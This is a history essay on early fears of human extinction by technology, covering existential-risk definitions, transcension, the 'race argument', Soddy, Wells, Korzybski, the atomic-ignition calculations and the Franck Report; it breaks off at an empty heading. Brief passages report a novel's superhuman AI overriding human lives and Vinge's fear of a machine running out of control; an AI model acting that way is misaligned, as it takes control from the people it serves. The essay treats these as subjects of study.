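# Early fears of human extinction by technology, and the race between transcension and disaster

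## What was feared, and what the race was between

Human extinction by technology means the death of every human being through something people have made, whether they use it on purpose or lose control of it. Nineteenth-century writers who imagined the end of the species mostly attributed it to natural causes, such as a comet, a plague or a dying sun. From about 1900, some scientists and writers began to expect it from technology instead. They feared atomic energy first, and later engineered germs, self-copying machines and artificial intelligence. Many of them believed humanity was in a race to become wiser, better governed or more than human before the disaster came.

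The idea of human extinction was fairly new. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on extinction risks, trace its late arrival to four obstacles. Most naturalists denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Before Darwin, scientists commonly placed human beings outside nature. In religious accounts of the last days, humanity always survived somewhere. And until the second half of the twentieth century, the slow running-down of the universe was the only thing scientists agreed could kill everybody, so anyone who feared for the species in 1910 or 1930 was reasoning ahead of the evidence.

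### Mass death, collapse and extinction

A warning that science will "destroy the world" can mean at least three things. The first is mass death, in which a very large number of people die, perhaps most of those alive, but the remaining society can recover. The second is a collapse of civilisation, in which the survivors lose the industry, institutions and knowledge that had supported a large population. The third is extinction, in which no humans are left.

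Early writers often moved from one feared outcome to another without distinguishing them, and readers can do the same even when the writer is more careful. In a 1983 article for the magazine *Parade*, which Beard and Torres quote, the astronomer Carl Sagan described the aftermath of a nuclear war. Within a few sentences he went from survivors starving, to the destruction of global civilisation, to "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". He had little doubt that civilisation would fall but claimed only that extinction was possible, a difference a frightened reader could easily miss.

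Evidence that a weapon could kill a billion people does not show that it could kill everyone. In *Existential Risks*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) left open whether an all-out nuclear war would exterminate humankind. He noted that scientists did not know its climatic effects well and that later arms races might produce larger arsenals than those of the Cold War. Survivors reduced to stone-age conditions might also be no hardier than any other animal species, in which case they would eventually die out too. Even if they lived on, they might never rebuild, because their predecessors had already used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, although surviving records would make rebuilding easier.

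Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they touch and how badly. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might finish the cities most likely to be targets without finishing humankind. He kept the term "existential risk" for dangers that are both global and beyond recovery: those whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". (The word refers to the existence of humankind and has no link with existentialism, an omission that *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter critical of the field, treats as more than a missed opportunity.)

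The second half of the definition extends it beyond extinction to outcomes that humanity could survive. It covers a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, and a world government so stable and so hostile to change that humanity stays as it is permanently. Beard and Torres explain that this wider definition grew from two moral views. One is a form of utilitarianism on which a universe with more happy lives is better, and the other is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. A reader who holds neither view can still regard extinction as the worst of disasters without being troubled by some of the other outcomes.

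Under this definition, a lasting failure to develop advanced technology is itself an existential disaster, so halting development would also lose the race. Bostrom wrote that without technology the chance of avoiding existential risks would be nil. The definition covers intelligent life that began on Earth, whether or not it is human, so a species-killing technology, one that could kill every human being, would not automatically meet the definition if worthy successors lived on.

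### Transcension and singularity

The other possible outcome of the race was transcension, which could produce those successors or transformed people. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, used the word for a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind brought about by advancing technology. He thought such a change had happened before, when language, civilisation and rational thought turned the experience of proto-human animals into human experience, and he saw no good reason to think the process had ended there.

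Goertzel borrowed the word "transcension" from Damien Broderick's novel *Transcension* (2002) and from the writings of the futurist John Smart. Broderick credited Anders Sandberg as the first transhumanist, as far as he knew, to use it systematically. In the novel, a superhuman AI rules the Earth, decides that maintaining human lives does not fit its other goals, and copies everyone into digital form before it moves on to another order of being. Goertzel used the word more broadly. He expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the general abilities of a human mind, to drive the change, but he also included genetic engineering, life extension and molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of things atom by atom with molecular machines.

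A singularity is a fast kind of transcension. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the word its narrower sense, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded" and nobody can predict events. The intelligence might be a computer, a network that "wakes up", a person closely joined to a machine, or a biologically improved human. Goertzel put more weight on speed. In his account, inventions arrive faster and faster until people have no time to learn to use one before the next appears, and AI systems take over most of the inventing.

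Transcension doesn't require such acceleration. Goertzel pointed out that it could come about through steady linear progress, or even through progress that keeps slowing down. He still thought a singularity extremely likely, and he admitted that the difference matters in practice, since nobody needs to worry now about a change that is ten thousand years away. Speed also determines whether transcension can save anyone, because a slow one would come too late to protect people from a weapon that is thirty years away.

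It is hard to rely on an event to rescue humanity when nobody can foresee what comes after it. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea on an internet mailing list, Hal Finney raised the comparison that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects, which suggests that people have no hope of understanding what would follow. Someone who believes that can hardly promise that what followed would be safe. Vinge made no such promise. He listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results, and thought that it might not be the most frightening one.

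### The race argument

The argument that joins the fear to the hope has nothing essential to do with an arms race between states, though rivalry between states is a common reason for thinking that nobody can stop a weapon. The contestants are a technology that could kill everyone and a development that would make people safe from it. In steps:

1. A destructive technology is coming.
2. Nobody can stop it for long.
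3. Some other development would end the danger.
4. People can hasten that development.
5. So they should hasten it.

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with this sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The word "early" makes this a race. By an ultraintelligent machine, he meant one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity.

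The claim that a destructive technology is coming is true only if the laws of nature permit the technology, somebody builds it, and it can reach the last survivors or keep them from ever rebuilding. Somebody must also set it off, by malice or by mistake. Goertzel thought this quite possible once technology had made it easy enough for a moderately intelligent person to destroy all life on Earth.

Much more of the dispute has been about whether the technology can be stopped. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Goertzel added that most people will not give up technologies they enjoy, and that the few who do will not change what the rest do. These arguments about incentives are weaker for some technologies than for others. Bostrom observed that imperfect regulation may be enough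 for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a machine that feeds and copies itself in the wild needs to escape only once. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, which inspectors can look for. The claim that a technology cannot be stopped for long therefore holds only where it is cheap to make and easy to hide, and where a single breach is fatal. Even then, a ban might delay the technology for years, which would be enough if the rescuer arrived in that time.

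Writers have proposed very different means of rescue. Some trusted education to make people less willing to use the weapons. Others wanted a world government to take the weapons away; Einstein, in a message that Beard and Torres quote, held that humanity could be safe only if a supranational organisation alone had authority to possess them. Good looked to superhuman intelligence. Settlement in space, which Russian cosmists were urging at the turn of the twentieth century, would put some people out of reach of a disaster on Earth.

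Each of these has to be strong enough for the danger and less dangerous than what it replaces. Education is gentle but slow, and a single unteachable person with the right machine might undo it. Goertzel, raised among Marxists by his own account, found it hard to believe that social means could perfect humanity, and put more trust in altering the human brain or building AI. A colony on Mars offers some protection against a plague but perhaps none against a hostile intelligence that can build rockets. Superhuman intelligence is the oddest case because it appears on both sides of the race. Good called for it as necessary for survival, while Vinge thought no law could prevent the same machine from running out of control. Bostrom replied to such worries that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually.

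People may be able to hasten a technology that would save them even if they cannot hold back one that would destroy them, because a ban needs nearly everyone to comply, whereas an invention needs only one group to succeed. Goertzel relied on this difference when he wrote that a small group could build artificial general intelligence and affect the whole world, even if most people felt doubtful or hostile. It helps the case for AI much more than the case for education or world government, which need millions of willing participants. The effort must also speed up the helpful technology more than the dangerous one. Goertzel expected molecular nanotechnology to supply powerful hardware for AI, and AI to bring vast advances in nanotechnology, so a push to one may speed up both.

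The conclusion also depends on a judgement about the risks of hurrying. Suppose that the destructive technology has a probability *p* of arriving first and killing everyone, and that the rescuer, if it arrives first, has a probability *q* of being a disaster itself. Humanity then survives with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Haste lowers *p*, but hurried work is likely to raise *q*. With invented figures of 50% for *p* and 10% for *q*, the chance of survival is 45%. If haste cuts *p* to 30% and raises *q* to 30%, the chance improves to 49%. If it raises *q* to 40% instead, the chance falls to 42%, and going slowly would have been better. So the argument needs an estimate of how much care is lost by hurrying, which the five steps don't include. They also don't address whether the rest of humanity has agreed to the gamble.

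### Silence, quiet work and warning

Someone who rejects the race argument may still fear extinction, and must then decide whether to say nothing, work quietly on a remedy, or warn the public. Silence leaves everyone else unprepared. Quiet work lets a few people decide for the whole species, and no outsider can catch their mistakes. A public warning may frighten people without helping them, damage the reputation of the person who gives it if the danger proves imaginary, or teach the dangerous idea to somebody who wants to use it.

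The last of these worries is based on real cases. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The work soon appeared in the open scientific literature, and Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain such knowledge once open research had produced it. He still wanted the public to be more aware of existential risks. He argued that democracies find it difficult to act decisively without some public support, and that they cannot wait for this kind of danger to be demonstrated. He added in a footnote that advocating a position at a particular time has its own consequences, which complicates any strategy.

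People's beliefs about what will save humanity affect whether they speak publicly or keep quiet. Anyone who trusts in education or world government has to speak, since neither can happen in private. Someone who trusts in a machine that a small team could build has reasons to keep quiet, because publicity may attract opponents or less careful rivals. Goertzel doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to go on living as they do now after a transcension, and he saw three ways to proceed: lie about it, persuade people that the rewards were worth the risk, or go ahead against the will of most of them. He chose persuasion because of his ethical principles. He wanted researchers to move fast, because he feared what people would do if they reached nanotechnology and radical genetic engineering first. The researchers would then present their findings to "the human race at large".

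## Scientific weapons and slow-moving societies, 1900–1939

The idea of a race between wisdom and weapons is older than the atomic bomb. It grew out of early research on radioactivity, much of which the chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford did together at McGill University in Montreal from 1901 to 1903. They found that radioactive atoms spontaneously turn into atoms of other elements and give off energy. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde then measured the energy and concluded that, weight for weight, it was a million times what any known explosive releases (Sclove 1989, *From Alchemy to Atomic War*).

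In 1903 Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", which possibly needed only a suitable detonator to make it "revert to chaos". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, credit him with being the first to draw public attention to the potential dangers of the new science. The same year, Rutherford playfully suggested to a colleague that a wave of atomic disintegration might run through all matter and turn the globe into helium. The colleague published the remark as a "nightmare dream of the scientific imagination". In a 1903 article reprinted in *The Discovery of Fission* (American Institute of Physics, 2007), the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* imagined an instrument that could blow up the whole earth at the touch of a key, but also suggested that the atom's power might make war impossible.

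Nobody would survive the explosion of the planet, so this was a fear of human extinction. But the physics gave it little support. Soddy himself explained in lectures that the break-up of one radioactive atom did not set off another, and that every attempt to speed up the decay had failed. Rutherford told a friend that if such a disaster were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This is a good argument against a natural detonator, but a weaker one against a detonator that people would have to build. In 1922 the chemist F. W. Aston considered whether a runaway reaction might detonate all the water on earth and turn it into a new star, but he thought the chance too remote to take seriously.

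### From atomic utopia to atomic war

For years Soddy told the public mainly about the benefits of atomic energy. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1908), a popular book based on his lectures, he imagined people using it to make deserts fertile, thaw the poles and turn the world into "one smiling Garden of Eden". He also speculated that a forgotten race had once mastered the atom and then lost everything through a single mistake, leaving behind the story of the Fall of Man. Some people must have survived to pass the story on, so the disaster he imagined ended a civilisation rather than the species.

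The novelist H. G. Wells read Soddy's book on holiday in Switzerland in 1913 and based *The World Set Free* (1914) on it, acknowledging in the dedication that the story owed "long passages" to Soddy's eleventh chapter. In the novel, a scientist learns to control atomic energy in 1933, and its spread through industry throws economies into disorder. A world war follows in the 1950s. Aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs", metal spheres containing an artificial element that keeps exploding and makes the ground uninhabitable for decades. The war destroys more than two hundred cities and leaves civilisation "on the brink of collapse" (Glenn 2015, *Radium Age 100 (12)*). The shock leads people to set up a world government to keep the peace. According to Ptak (2018), atomic energy then solves most material problems, and many people no longer need to work and become artists.

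Wells was therefore writing about ruin and recovery. In his novel, people gain wisdom after a catastrophe, which is possible only if enough of them survive to learn from it. The novel's readers included physicists such as Leo Szilard, and the Nuclear Museum traces his fascination with atomic energy to the book.

Soddy praised the novel but did not share its optimism. By then he was a professor at Aberdeen and was doing military research for the First World War. Sclove thinks the war and the novel together changed his mind. Before the war, nitrogen fixation had replaced scarce natural fertilisers. Soddy now watched chemists use it to make explosives on a huge scale, and he saw his own radium go into luminous paint for military instruments. Wells's novel gave him a concrete picture of what might come next.

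In November 1915 Soddy asked members of the Independent Labour Party in Aberdeen to imagine the present war if one pound of an explosive could do the work of 150 tons of dynamite. A history professor had assured him in 1900 that there would never be another war, and others had believed that modern weapons made war unthinkable. Soddy now concluded that no invention, however destructive, would end war by itself. In the same year he told the local Workers' Educational Association that advances in physical science promised "to be annihilating, unless, before it is too late", the moral and spiritual forces of society made an equal advance, of which he saw no sign.

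This is a race argument in which moral progress would avert the disaster, although "annihilating" overstates the case he described. A war fought with such explosives could kill vast numbers and wreck whole countries, but he gave no reason to think it would kill everyone.

In *Science and Life*, a collection of his Aberdeen addresses and articles, Soddy (1920) suggested that morals lagged behind technology because human nature had adapted over a long time to surroundings that barely changed, and coal and machinery had then altered those surroundings within a few generations. Labourers felt the change first, while wealth and privilege protected other people from it and let them resist longer, so reform had to come from below. Soddy doubted that people were "ripe" for a far larger increase in their powers, and he wanted the young to learn science as they learned their mother tongue, especially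 those who would govern.

Other scientists shared the worry but did not campaign about it. Rutherford said in 1916 that he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington wondered whether atomic energy would serve the well-being of the human race "or … its suicide". Soddy kept up his warnings for decades, with little effect. In a 1926 book quoted by Chemistry World, he wrote that if atomic energy were discovered tomorrow, "there is not a nation that would not throw itself heart and soul" into applying it to war. He cautioned scientists in the journal *Nature* against taking part uncritically in war research, and in 1935 he led an unsuccessful attempt to make the Royal Society more democratic. He also put much of his effort into unorthodox theories of money, which damaged his credibility.

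In *The Outline of History* (1920), Wells wrote that human history was becoming more and more a race between education and catastrophe. A world war had by then ended without producing the world government he had envisioned. Education now had to come before the disaster instead of resulting from it. Wells did not specify here how large the catastrophe would be.

### Korzybski's widening gap

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish nobleman left with lasting injuries by the war, tried to explain why the gap between power and wisdom should keep growing, which Wells's sentence and Soddy's warnings do not explain. In *Manhood of Humanity*, Korzybski (1921) began with what he considered the defining human ability, that of each generation to build on the knowledge it inherits. He called this time-binding.

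If people's additions to knowledge are proportional to what they already know, the total grows by a constant multiple. In symbols, a stock of knowledge *K* becomes (1 + *c*)*K* a generation later, where *c* is the share added. According to *Man As An Exponential Power* (2008), an account of his work on the book, Korzybski was trying out the formula *y* = 2<sup>*x*</sup> on scrap stationery by May 1920, next to a drawing of branching lines that multiplied in the same way. His published argument runs as follows:

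1. One invention leads to several more, so science and technology grow geometrically, by multiplication.
2. Ethics, law, economics and government grow arithmetically, by addition, or at best by a much slower multiplication.
3. These parts of life depend on one another, so the difference between them puts society under strain.
4. The strain builds until a revolution or war forces institutions to adjust.
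5. The adjustment doesn't last, because the two rates of growth are still different.

Korzybski illustrated the two rates with a series that doubles (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) and a series that rises by two (2, 4, 6, 8 and so on). The first ten terms add up to 2,046 in the doubling series and 110 in the other. He stated the general rule for multipliers of 2 or more, but a series with any multiplier above 1 will eventually overtake one that rises by a fixed amount.

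To see how the strain leads to wars, suppose that a society can tolerate a gap of up to 10 units between its technology and its institutions, that a wider gap causes war, and that each war raises institutions to the level of technology. The growth rates are Korzybski's, but the other assumptions are invented.

| Generation | Technology | Institutions | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Peace |
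| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Peace |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 2 | Peace |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 | Peace |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 22 | War; institutions rise to 32 |
| 6 | 64 | 34 | 30 | War; institutions rise to 64 |
| 7 | 128 | 66 | 62 | War; institutions rise to 128 |

After four quiet generations, every generation has a war, and each war closes a wider gap than the one before. Korzybski likewise concluded that upheavals come "not only with increasing violence but with increasing frequency". But whether wars become more frequent depends on how much strain a society can bear. If war breaks out only when technology is more than double institutions, the first war still comes in generation 5, but later wars come at a steady rate of one every two generations. Korzybski had no measurements to help him choose between such rules. Nobody has a unit for good government, and he mostly asked readers to look at the state of the world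 as evidence that it grows by addition.

Korzybski wanted law and government to advance as fast as technology. He blamed their slowness on old habits, empty philosophy, self-serving politicians and vested interests, but above all on a false idea of human beings as animals, or as animals with something supernatural added. He thought that once people understood themselves as time-binders, they could create a science of "Human Engineering" that would bring this about. He proposed a Department of Coordination or Cooperation, which would help people cooperate in farming, manufacturing, finance and distribution. *Korzybski* (2014), a biography, describes this proposal as "admittedly vague". After publication he left such applications to others.

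*Manhood of Humanity* could be considered the first general analysis of existential risk. Korzybski looked for a single cause behind many disasters, whatever the weapon, and asked people to think "for the preservation of the life of humanity". He also expected the cycle of violence to continue forever unless somebody removed its cause. If war kept setting a civilisation back forever, its potential might count as permanently curtailed.

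The claim still gives Korzybski too much credit. Soddy had connected scientific power, moral delay and annihilation six years earlier, though without a formula. In Korzybski's scheme, each war also restores a kind of balance, so society recovers from the disaster. If every war is more violent than the last, one may eventually be too violent for any recovery, but he names no such point in the chapter where he sets out the argument. He doesn't explain how a war could kill everybody or estimate how likely that is. His warning that humanity must "produce or perish" is about feeding the existing population. He had a theory of why societies become dangerous to themselves, but it would take a further argument to conclude that humanity could go extinct.

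### Whether morals can catch up

Korzybski assumed that a better science of human beings would produce better conduct. In the 1920s, two British writers disagreed about whether science could be trusted to improve life unless people improved separately. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces a chain of writing about the future to *Daedalus*, a bestselling 1923 essay by the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane predicted abundant clean energy and greater wealth. He also expected people to use genetics to become taller, healthier and cleverer, and to grow babies in artificial wombs.

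He knew that this would disgust many readers. Almost every biological invention, he wrote, would seem "indecent and unnatural" to people who had never heard of it. The remark suggests an answer to the fear that science advances faster than morals, which is that some apparent moral decline is only unfamiliarity and fades as people get used to the invention.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who signed a manifesto against nuclear weapons three decades later, took a darker view in *Icarus* (1924). In Bostrom's summary, Russell argued that without more kindliness in the world, technological power would mainly increase people's ability to harm one another. Haldane's answer doesn't address this, because people can get used to artificial wombs without becoming any kinder, and getting used to a new weapon may make them readier to fire it. But Russell's argument gives no reason to expect the harm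 to reach everyone. That would depend on how much power people get, and his argument covers only what they will do with it.

When most of these writers pictured human extinction, they usually had in mind a physical accident that they doubted could happen. They seriously feared war, but described it as causing mass death or the ruin of civilisation. Eddington's "suicide" of the race comes closest to linking war with extinction, but he posed it as a question and did not describe how it could happen.

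Their remedies were mostly education, better government and greater kindness. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined a much deeper change in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), which Bostrom counts among the works that followed *Daedalus*. In this early picture of transcension, Bernal speculated about space colonies, artificial body parts, and minds improved through advances in psychology and social science. This offered a way around Russell's difficulty, at least in principle, since people who could redesign their minds might not have to wait for kindness to spread by teaching. But they would still have to decide what to change using the minds they already had.

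## The atomic scientists' calculations and warnings, 1933–1955

Soddy had explained to his audiences that the break-up of one radioactive atom does not set off another. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then living in Britain, saw how one break-up could set off others. If a neutron could break a nucleus so that two or more neutrons came out, each of those could break another nucleus, and the number of broken nuclei would keep doubling. About 80 doublings turn one reaction into 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not yet know of an element that behaved this way, but he saw the military uses of one, and according to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, he took care to keep the idea secret.

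### From secrecy to the letter to Roosevelt

The secret held for five years, mostly because hardly anyone else had thought of it. Ord counts only one other person who had, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau in 1934, and Landau made little of it. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. Szilard meant to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep quiet about what might follow, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer independently realised, within about a week of one another, that a chain reaction might be possible.

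Szilard began a long struggle to keep Fermi quiet. Joliot-Curie's team decided to publish, and in April 1939 their second article in *Nature* showed that fission released enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. On 29 April the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions. The same day, Germans held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a project immediately afterward. Szilard's plan for secrecy needed the consent of every physicist who thought of a chain reaction, which was easy to think of once fission had been discovered.

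After he failed to keep the knowledge from Germany, he tried to get the United States to use it first. In August 1939 he wrote a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), a study of how astrophysics fed into technology, describes the letter as advocating developing the bomb before any laboratory experiment had shown that an explosion would work. The letters to Roosevelt mentioned Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a German physicist with close ties to his government, who would know that such a weapon was possible.

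This race argument was unusual because the danger and the protection against it were the same weapon, held by different countries. It also depended on a guess about Germany's progress. The German project was real, but Ord finds evidence that its scientists never considered a bomb using fast neutrons. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. Szilard could not have known of this German oversight in 1939, and nobody in America knew of it for most of the war. Einstein later called his part in the affair the greatest mistake of his life.

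The letter may have hastened the bomb less than its fame suggests. Roosevelt gave his support, but for about three years the work was left to what Ord describes as a badly run committee with few resources. British physicists sent a report with a better theory of the bomb, but the committee's head filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The Americans began to commit themselves only when Mark Oliphant, an Australian on the British project, flew over to ask what had happened. They spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

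### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, wondered whether the heat of a fission bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which would cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Teller's idea had a definite mechanism that physicists could check, unlike the runaway disintegration that Rutherford had joked about in 1903.

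Oppenheimer travelled by train to discuss the question with Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that the two men discussed it at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and concluded that they needed more experiments. Teller recalled in a Web of Stories recording that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate site. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and would not have bothered to make the trip.

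Compton later gave the novelist Pearl Buck a more dramatic account, which she published in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces a passage in which he says it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". If Compton really reasoned this way in 1942, he had put a limit on the race argument while the race was on, because people might recover from losing to Germany but not from extinction.

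The physicists went ahead with the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. On the eve of the test, Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the air and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. When James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw the flash, he thought for an instant that the air had ignited.

#### The 1946 report

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, but it is unclear how closely the reasoning before the test matched the 1946 report. LA-602 compares the rate at which hot air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy as radiation. If the loss is greater, the air cools and the burning dies out.

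They calculated the gain as follows:

1. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the most dangerous likely result is a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The three assumed that every fusion released this much.
2. The chance of fusion depends on how large a target each nucleus presents to the other, its cross section. Nobody had measured this for nitrogen, so they used the geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10<sup>−24</sup> square centimetres). This amounts to assuming that nuclei fuse whenever they touch.
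3. Because nuclei repel each other electrically, slow ones seldom touch. The authors did one calculation that allowed for this and another that ignored it, which made fusion look easier than it is.

In symbols, the gain for each nitrogen nucleus is ½*n*⟨*σv*⟩*Q*. Here *n* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, *σ* the cross section, *v* the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *Q* the 17.7 MeV. The angle brackets mean an average over all speeds, and the half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. With a constant cross section of 2 barns, the gain is about 0.42√*T* MeV per microsecond, where *T* is the temperature in MeV. (A temperature of 1 MeV is nearly 12 billion degrees.)

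Hot nuclei lose some of their energy to the electrons around them, which give off X-rays as they swerve past the nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

The paper's "safety factor" is the energy loss divided by the energy gain. It is in the thousands at lower temperatures and falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of 1.6 just above 10 MeV. At 10 MeV the formula gives a gain of about 1.3 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus, so a factor of 1.6 means a loss of about 2.1. The air would still cool, even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger.

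The margin at Trinity was far larger than 1.6. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to more than 100 billion degrees, because the fast helium nuclei travel about that far before they give up their energy. The physicists estimated that this would take the complete fission of over a million kilograms of material, even if all the energy went into the air. They thought at most 1% of it would. The Trinity bomb fell short of this requirement by a factor of roughly a hundred million.

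They also considered larger bombs. Wiescher and Langanke think the report's abstract left open the danger from these, but the abstract's next sentence mostly rules it out. Inside a larger ball of hot air, X-rays collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy, so even a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres would not start a chain reaction.

The report ends less confidently. It acknowledges "the distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning might keep itself going, and adds that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause shock and radioactive contamination catastrophic for the whole world. It describes further work as highly desirable because the argument is complex and lacks good experimental support.

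Other scientists later did much of that work. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how easily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse, without telling the experimenters directly why the figures were needed. Nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation under any circumstances. Igniting an ocean would take both about twenty times its actual concentration of heavy hydrogen and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

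#### Whether Trinity was reckless

The atmosphere was never going to burn, but that does not settle whether it was right to run the test. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an essay that defends the physicists, quotes Bethe telling the journalist John Horgan that he had been completely certain it would not. It also reports the objection of Toby Ord and others that the calculation might have contained an error. If, to use invented figures, one such calculation in 1,000 has a serious flaw and one flawed calculation in 100 hides a real disaster, the risk is 1 in 100,000. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that equals an expected loss of 23,000 lives, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

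Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report ignored the reaction between nitrogen and the bomb's neutrons, which makes radioactive carbon. Bomb tests later doubled the share of this carbon in the atmosphere. The reaction could not ignite anything, but its omission shows that a careful list of dangers can be incomplete. In Bethe's favour, only an enormous error could have closed the gap between the bomb and the conditions for ignition, and the electrical repulsion between nuclei was among the best understood facts in physics. The objection has more force against the decision to keep the question among a few officials and scientists, since everyone on Earth bore the risk, however small.

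The physicist Percy Bridgman made a similar complaint in 1946, before a planned underwater test. He worried that a bomb might set off fusion in water, and thought the argument for taking even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe was "exceedingly weak". He was just as worried that the public would turn against science if it learned that scientists had been careless. In a magazine article that March, since reposted, Bethe (2020) explained to the public that even at 20 million degrees, a star takes several billion years to burn its hydrogen, which is at least 10<sup>17</sup> times slower than an explosion.

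Teller had already told Fermi in October 1945 that the danger of a hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour, not physics. Most of the scientists' public warnings over the next ten years were about human behaviour too.

### The Franck Report

The first organised warning was a secret report. On 1 June 1945, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), a government committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton briefed his Chicago staff the next day, and Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes a flurry of activity there. Germany had surrendered in May, ending the fear that had led many of the scientists to build the bomb. James Franck, a German-born physicist, formed a committee of seven that included Szilard and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted its report.

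Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began *The Franck Report* by explaining why they felt entitled to speak about politics. For five years they had belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". Science had often supplied a defence against its own weapons, but they could not promise one against nuclear weapons. Protection would have to come from "the political organization of the world".

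They then argued that secrecy could not last. The basic science was common knowledge, the Soviet Union was unlikely to lack uranium, and other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. Having more bombs would not make America safe either, because a rival who feared falling behind would be tempted to strike first. Ten tons of atomic explosive might destroy 500 square miles of cities and industry. If no agreement could prevent such an attack, they thought the country could protect itself only by scattering its cities and factories so widely that attacking them would not be worthwhile.

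From this they drew a conclusion about Japan, and they tried to make it hold whatever one believed about the chances of international control:

- If control was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed. America should demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, and be able to say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use."
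- If control was unlikely, revealing the bomb in any way would start the arms race. America should then put off even a demonstration, in order to lengthen its lead.

These scientists are famous for warning the world, but they also argued for continued silence. They had doubts about it, since secrets might leak and a hidden programme would make other countries suspicious. Their argument is also incomplete because they said little about the people who would die if the war went on, except that the first bombs might not be enough to make Japan surrender.

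The authors wrote of "total mutual destruction", but they meant the destruction of nations, not human extinction, and they thought that Russia and China could survive a nuclear attack. They suggested that an international board could ration uranium ore or track every pound after it left the mine, and argued that no country should rely on a written promise without inspection.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the government committee met on 21 June and reaffirmed that it saw no alternative to using the bomb. Szilard then collected signatures for a petition to President Truman, which also failed. Officials released a censored version of the Franck Report in early 1946. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that the censor changed a weapon "a million times more destructive" than a rocket bomb to one a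 thousand times more destructive, and blotted out a sentence after the passage about Germany.

### Warning the public

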